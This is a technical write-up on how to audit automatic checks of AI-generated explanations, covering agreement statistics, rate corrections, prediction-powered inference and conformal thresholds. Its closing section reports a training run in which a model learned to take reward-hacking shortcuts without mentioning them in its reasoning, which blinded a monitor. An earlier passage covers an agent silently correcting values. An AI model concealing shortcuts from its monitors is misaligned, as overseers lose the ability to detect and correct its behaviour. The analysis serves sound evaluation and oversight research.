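Adeniji and colleagues show how to combine the two kinds of audit. One of their rules flags cases in which an agent silently replaces a wrong calculator value with the right one. The rule had flagged 1,020 events and left 2,148 unflagged, and the blind annotators received 30 of each, mixed together. The first annotator could decide 23 of the flagged events and confirmed 20, or 87%. This annotator also found silent replacements in 10 of the 24 unflagged events that could be decided, which an audit of flagged events alone would have missed. Scaled up to the full sets, the rule caught about 887 replacements and missed about 895, so it found only about half of them.

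The second annotator confirmed 75% of the flagged events, and their labels imply that the rule found 71% of the replacements. The two annotators differed mainly in how they applied the definition. In 8 of the 10 events that the first annotator counted as missed, the agent had run the same calculation again. The researchers' definition excludes such events, and the second annotator excluded all eight. Without them, the first annotator's estimate of the share of replacements found rises from 50% to 83%.

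## Measuring how much review a check can replace

Once experts have labelled a sample that includes both explanations the check passed and ones it flagged, a developer can calculate how much expert review the check can replace. The answer depends on whether the developer needs to know how many explanations are wrong or which ones. Suppose experts label 1,000 explanations and find that 100 are wrong, and an automatic check flags 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the correct ones.

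| | Check passes | Check flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The check flags 60% of wrong explanations (its catch rate) and 5% of correct ones (its false-alarm rate).

### Agreement, kappa and the base rate

The check agrees with the experts on 855 + 60 = 915 explanations, or 91.5%. But a check that never flagged anything would agree with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa exposes such a check by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

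kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The experts call 90% of the explanations correct and the check passes 89.5%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept an explanation 0.90 × 0.895 = 80.55% of the time and both would reject it 0.10 × 0.105 = 1.05% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 81.6%, and kappa is (0.915 − 0.816) ÷ (1 − 0.816), or about 0.54. For the check that never flags anything, chance agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.

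The check passes 89.5% of the explanations, nearly the same as the 90% that are actually correct, because its 40 false passes and 45 false alarms almost cancel out, as the lenient citation verifier's errors did. But the 40 incorrect explanations it passes still reach readers.

When the same check runs on a set with a different share of wrong explanations, its errors no longer cancel out, even if its catch and false-alarm rates stay the same.

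| Share wrong | Agreement | Kappa | Reported correct | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.7% | 0.17 | 94.5% | 99% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 0.54 | 89.5% | 90% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 0.60 | 78.5% | 70% |

When 30% of the explanations are wrong, the check passes 120 wrong ones and rejects only 35 correct ones, so it makes the explainer look 8.5 points better than it is. Kappa is highest at this error rate. When 1% are wrong, kappa falls to 0.17, even though the check is no worse at distinguishing correct explanations from wrong ones. A low kappa can therefore result from a poor check or from a set of explanations that are nearly all correct.

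Both causes seem to be present in the results of *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text that explains its decisions. Two judge models, one Gemma and one Qwen, compared the explanations with the evidence the detector supplied. They agreed on 93.8% of the 454 explanations for which both gave a readable answer, with a kappa of 0.103. The published percentages imply that both judges passed 424 explanations, Qwen alone rejected 23, Gemma alone rejected 5, and both rejected 2.

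Even if Qwen's 25 rejections had included all 7 of Gemma's, kappa would have been only 0.42, because the judges rejected so few explanations and differed in strictness. They also mostly rejected different explanations. The counts are too small to support further conclusions, since one more shared rejection would have raised kappa to 0.17 and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.04. No person labelled these explanations, so the 93.8% does not measure agreement with experts.

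Some researchers prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to skew, such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the citation study by Goo and colleagues, two verifiers agreed on 92% of 300 citations, with a kappa of 0.26 and an AC1 of 0.91. However, AC1 can be misleadingly high. It gives 0.90 to the check in the first table and 0.89 to a check that never flags anything. The catch rate and false-alarm rate, with the counts behind them, are more informative than any of these summaries.

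High agreement also leaves room for a large error in the reported rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if agreement is r, the reported rate can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In the example, the check and the experts disagree on 85 explanations. If all 85 were false passes, the check would report 98.5% correct, and if all were false alarms, it would report 81.5%. Without further information, a developer could rely on this check to rank two explainers only if their true rates differed by more than 17 points.

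### Correcting the reported rate

If a developer knows the check's two error rates, simple algebra can recover the true share of wrong explanations. The flags are a mixture of caught errors and false alarms:

flagged share = catch rate × share wrong + false-alarm rate × (1 − share wrong)

Solving this for the share wrong gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

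share wrong = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the original set, this is (0.105 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10. For the set with more errors, it is (0.215 − 0.05) ÷ 0.55 = 0.30. Both answers are exact because the example assumes the error rates are known and don't change.

The catch rate is estimated from a limited number of wrong explanations, so it is imprecise. Suppose experts found 30 wrong explanations and the check flagged 18 of them. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The estimated share of wrong explanations in the second set would then range from 45% down to 24%. Finding even 30 errors would take about 300 readings in a set where 10% of the explanations are wrong.

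The correction is also unstable when a check barely distinguishes correct from incorrect reasoning. The three evaluators tested on CodeRQ-Bench together flagged 37% of the incorrect reasoning and 34% of the correct reasoning, so the formula would divide by the difference, 0.03. One extra percentage point of flags would raise the estimated share of errors by 33 points.

The correction can make an estimate worse if the error rates come from a different explainer. In the study by Mermigkis and colleagues, the verifier qwen3:30b flagged 36.5% of DeepSeek's explanations, while human labels put the share that were wrong at 32.5%. Correcting the verifier's figure with its error rates on gpt-oss's explanations (a catch rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%) gives 40%, which is further from the human figure than the uncorrected 36.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes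 both error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output, which should help if the developer has labels for each kind.

### Adding a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates by measuring the check's bias afresh on each new set. Experts label a small random sample from the set, the check labels that sample and everything else, and the developer calculates:

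estimated correct rate = check's pass rate on the unlabelled explanations + average of (expert label − check label) on the labelled sample

A label is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so when the check's label is subtracted from the expert's, each false pass contributes −1 to the average difference, each false alarm contributes +1, and agreement contributes 0. Suppose the check has labelled 1,000 explanations from the source with 30% errors, and experts label another 200 from that source. If the sample of 200 is typical, it contains 24 false passes and 7 false alarms, and the average difference is (7 − 24) ÷ 200 = −0.085. Adding this to the check's pass rate of 0.785 gives an estimate of 0.70, the true rate.

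The estimate is right on average however bad the check is, provided that the sample is random and the expert labels are sound. A bad check only makes it less precise. If N explanations have only the check's label and n have both, then:

variance = variance of check labels ÷ N + variance of (check label − expert label) ÷ n

With a weak check, this variance can be larger than the variance of the average of the 200 expert labels alone. The usual remedy is a weighted average of the two estimates, with the weight chosen to minimise the variance. The table shows the 95% margins of error for the example, with N = 1,000 and n = 200.

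| Method | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±6.4 points |
| Expert labels and check, unweighted | ±4.5 points | ±5.9 points |
| Expert labels and check, best weight | ±3.6 points | ±5.3 points |

On the original set, the unweighted formula does slightly worse than the expert labels alone. With the best weight, the 200 expert labels are equivalent to about 264.

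### How few labels a judge can save

Running the check on more explanations helps only up to a point, because the developer still has to estimate its bias from the expert labels. Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited automatic labels, the check can multiply the value of each expert label by no more than:

maximum gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the check's labels and the experts'. For yes-or-no labels it equals the Matthews correlation, which Nguyen Tung and colleagues reported for MetaReJ. A check can save at most ρ² of the expert labels, so MetaReJ, with a correlation of 0.39, could save at most about 15%. The check in the example has a ρ of 0.54 on the original set and could save at most 29%. The best verifier in the study by Mermigkis and colleagues, which had a machine-readable record to compare with the explanation, had a correlation of about 0.86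 with the human labels and could save up to 74%.

Many judges are right no more often than the model they grade. Dorner and colleagues prove that if such a judge is right at least half the time, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the expert labels. A developer who needed 1,000 labels would still need at least 500.

This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the explainer does. Suppose an explainer is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a judge labels 900 of the 1,000 correctly. If the judge catches 40 of the 50 wrong explanations, it misses 10, and its other 90 mistakes must be correct explanations that it flagged as wrong. Fewer than a third of its flags are correct, and it could save only about 21% of the expert labels.

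The gain under these conditions is therefore at most a factor of two, and it was often much smaller in the experiments, which used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no judgements, the possible gain exceeded two only when leading models of the time graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even in some cases where the judge was better than the model it graded. Judges that gave a probability did somewhat better. The models are old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets the conditions, including a poorly instructed crowdworker.

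High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A check that flagged a random 10% of the explanations in the original set would agree with the experts about 82% of the time and give almost exactly the correct rate. But it would save no review, because its correlation with the expert labels would be zero.

The limit rises if judging is easier than the original task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the explainer could multiply the value of the labels by up to four. This is another reason to give a judge an answer key or a record where one exists.

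### Setting a threshold with a known catch rate

Prediction-powered inference estimates how many explanations are wrong, but it doesn't identify the 40 false passes. A developer who uses the check as a filter needs to control how many errors get through. Goo and colleagues do this for citations with split conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set the threshold for flagging. The method requires a check that gives a score, here the estimated probability that the passage supports the sentence.

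The developer collects n citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorts them from the lowest score to the highest, and chooses a tolerance α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 unsupported citations and a tolerance of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. The check flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of the 99 scores. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions in the ranking, from below the lowest score to above the highest. The check flags it in 90 of those positions, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%.

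The "+ 1" matters for small samples. With 25 calibration cases and a 90% target, Goo and colleagues found that a threshold set at the ordinary 90th percentile caught 85% of unsupported citations, while the conformal threshold caught 92%. With 200 cases, the difference almost vanished. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular threshold can still fall short of the target.

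Only wrong cases count towards n. In the original set of 1,000 explanations, experts would have to read nearly all of them to find 99 errors. The threshold could then be reused on later explanations, but only if the new errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that the two sets are as similar as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool.

Goo and colleagues show what happens when this assumption fails. Their calibration cases paired sentences with irrelevant passages from the same paper, which were easy for the verifier to reject. Its average score for them was 0.20. A threshold set to catch 90% of these pairs also caught 90% of similar pairs held back for testing. But on 71 claims that people had labelled unsupported, where the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim, the average score was 0.50 and the same threshold caught only 37%. A threshold set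 for a 98% catch rate caught 61%.

The drug X citation is closer to this second group. Goo and colleagues chose these cases to be difficult, so the catch rate on a typical system's errors is probably between 37% and 90%. A new threshold based on the difficult cases restored the 90% rate, but it flagged about 46% of the citations in real answers, whereas the original threshold flagged 3% to 6% for the two literature-search systems tested. At 46%, the filter would save only about half of the reading.

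They recommend recalibrating for each new system by labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. A random sample of the system's citations would be safer, because flagged citations have low scores by definition, and a threshold based on them alone would not account for the high-scoring errors that the filter missed. The developer would also need more than 200 labels to obtain 200 unsupported citations.

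### Designing the audit

All of these methods depend on labels from the system in use, and a good audit collects them from both passes and flags. In the original example, experts might read 50 of the 105 flagged explanations and 150 of the 895 that passed. If they find 29 wrong among the flags and 7 wrong among the passes, scaling up each group separately gives 105 × 29 ÷ 50 ≈ 61 caught errors and 895 × 7 ÷ 150 ≈ 42 false passes, for a catch rate of about 59%. Pooling the 200 labels without scaling would give an error rate of 18%, which is too high because the audit deliberately sampled a larger share of the flags than of the passes.

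The estimate of 42 false passes is rough, because seven errors in a sample of 150 are consistent with about 20 to 83 false passes among all the passes. Even if the experts had found no errors in the sample, there could still have been about 18 false passes in total.

When experts read every flag anyway, the flags need no separate sample, so the whole audit sample can be drawn from the passes. Experts would then read 105 flags and 150 passes, or 255 explanations instead of 1,000, and about 33 of the 745 unread explanations would be wrong. If 30% of the explanations were wrong, experts would read 365, and about 97 of the remaining 635 would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong explanation does, which these formulas don't measure.

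The audit should also separate explanations of right predictions from explanations of wrong ones. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong explanations are for wrong predictions, and the other 40 give bad reasons for right predictions. A check that actually tests only the prediction could flag the first 60 and pass the other 40. Its overall catch rate would be 60%, the same as in the example, but it would be useless for finding bad reasons for right predictions. Auditors can discover this only if they record whether each prediction was right and calculate the catch rate for each group. Often nobody knows at first whether a prediction is right, so the reviewers have to establish it or wait for the outcome.

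The choice of labellers also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a judge model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, so a test of their reliability would not have revealed the problem. The groups differed in procedure as well as expertise, since only the experts saw one another's first scores before rating again, so the study can't show why their ratings diverged. Even if the developer had carefully corrected for the judge's bias, an audit based on the crowdworkers' labels would have estimated what crowdworkers think of the summaries.

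Finally, a developer needs to repeat the audit when the explainer, the judge, the prompts or the kind of case changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks whether judges trained for grading remain useful as the models around them change. A sudden change in the flagged share is a useful warning, but the developer can identify the cause only with new expert labels. If the check's flags rise from 10.5% to 21.5%, the share of wrong explanations may have risen from 10% to 30%. Or that share may still be 10%, and the false-alarm rate may have risen from 5% to about 17%.

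### When the check becomes a training target

Training an explainer to pass the check is a particularly damaging change because it favours the errors that the check misses. An explainer can avoid a flag by giving a correct explanation or by making an error that the check doesn't detect, and the training rewards both equally. Suppose that training eliminates the 60 flagged errors in the example, but only half of those explanations become correct while the other half contain new errors that pass. Wrong explanations fall from 100 to 70, but false passes rise from 40 to 70, and the catch rate falls from 60% to zero.

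Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this, in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. A penalty on the reasoning can train the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it stops taking them.

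Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably responsible. This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

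If a monitor had caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, its catch rate would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, from 100 to 126. The monitor would have flagged 89 at first and 80 at the end. Dividing 80 by the original catch rate gives an estimate of about 90 shortcuts, so the number would appear to have fallen by 10% when it had actually risen by 26%.

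The same problem affects the other methods. A conformal threshold calibrated before training loses its guarantee, since the remaining errors are not a random draw from the earlier ones. Prediction-powered inference still works if experts label a fresh random sample after training, but the check will save fewer labels if its correlation with the experts' labels has fallen. A developer who trains on one check can keep a different one out of training for audits, though it will help only if it catches errors that the first one misses.
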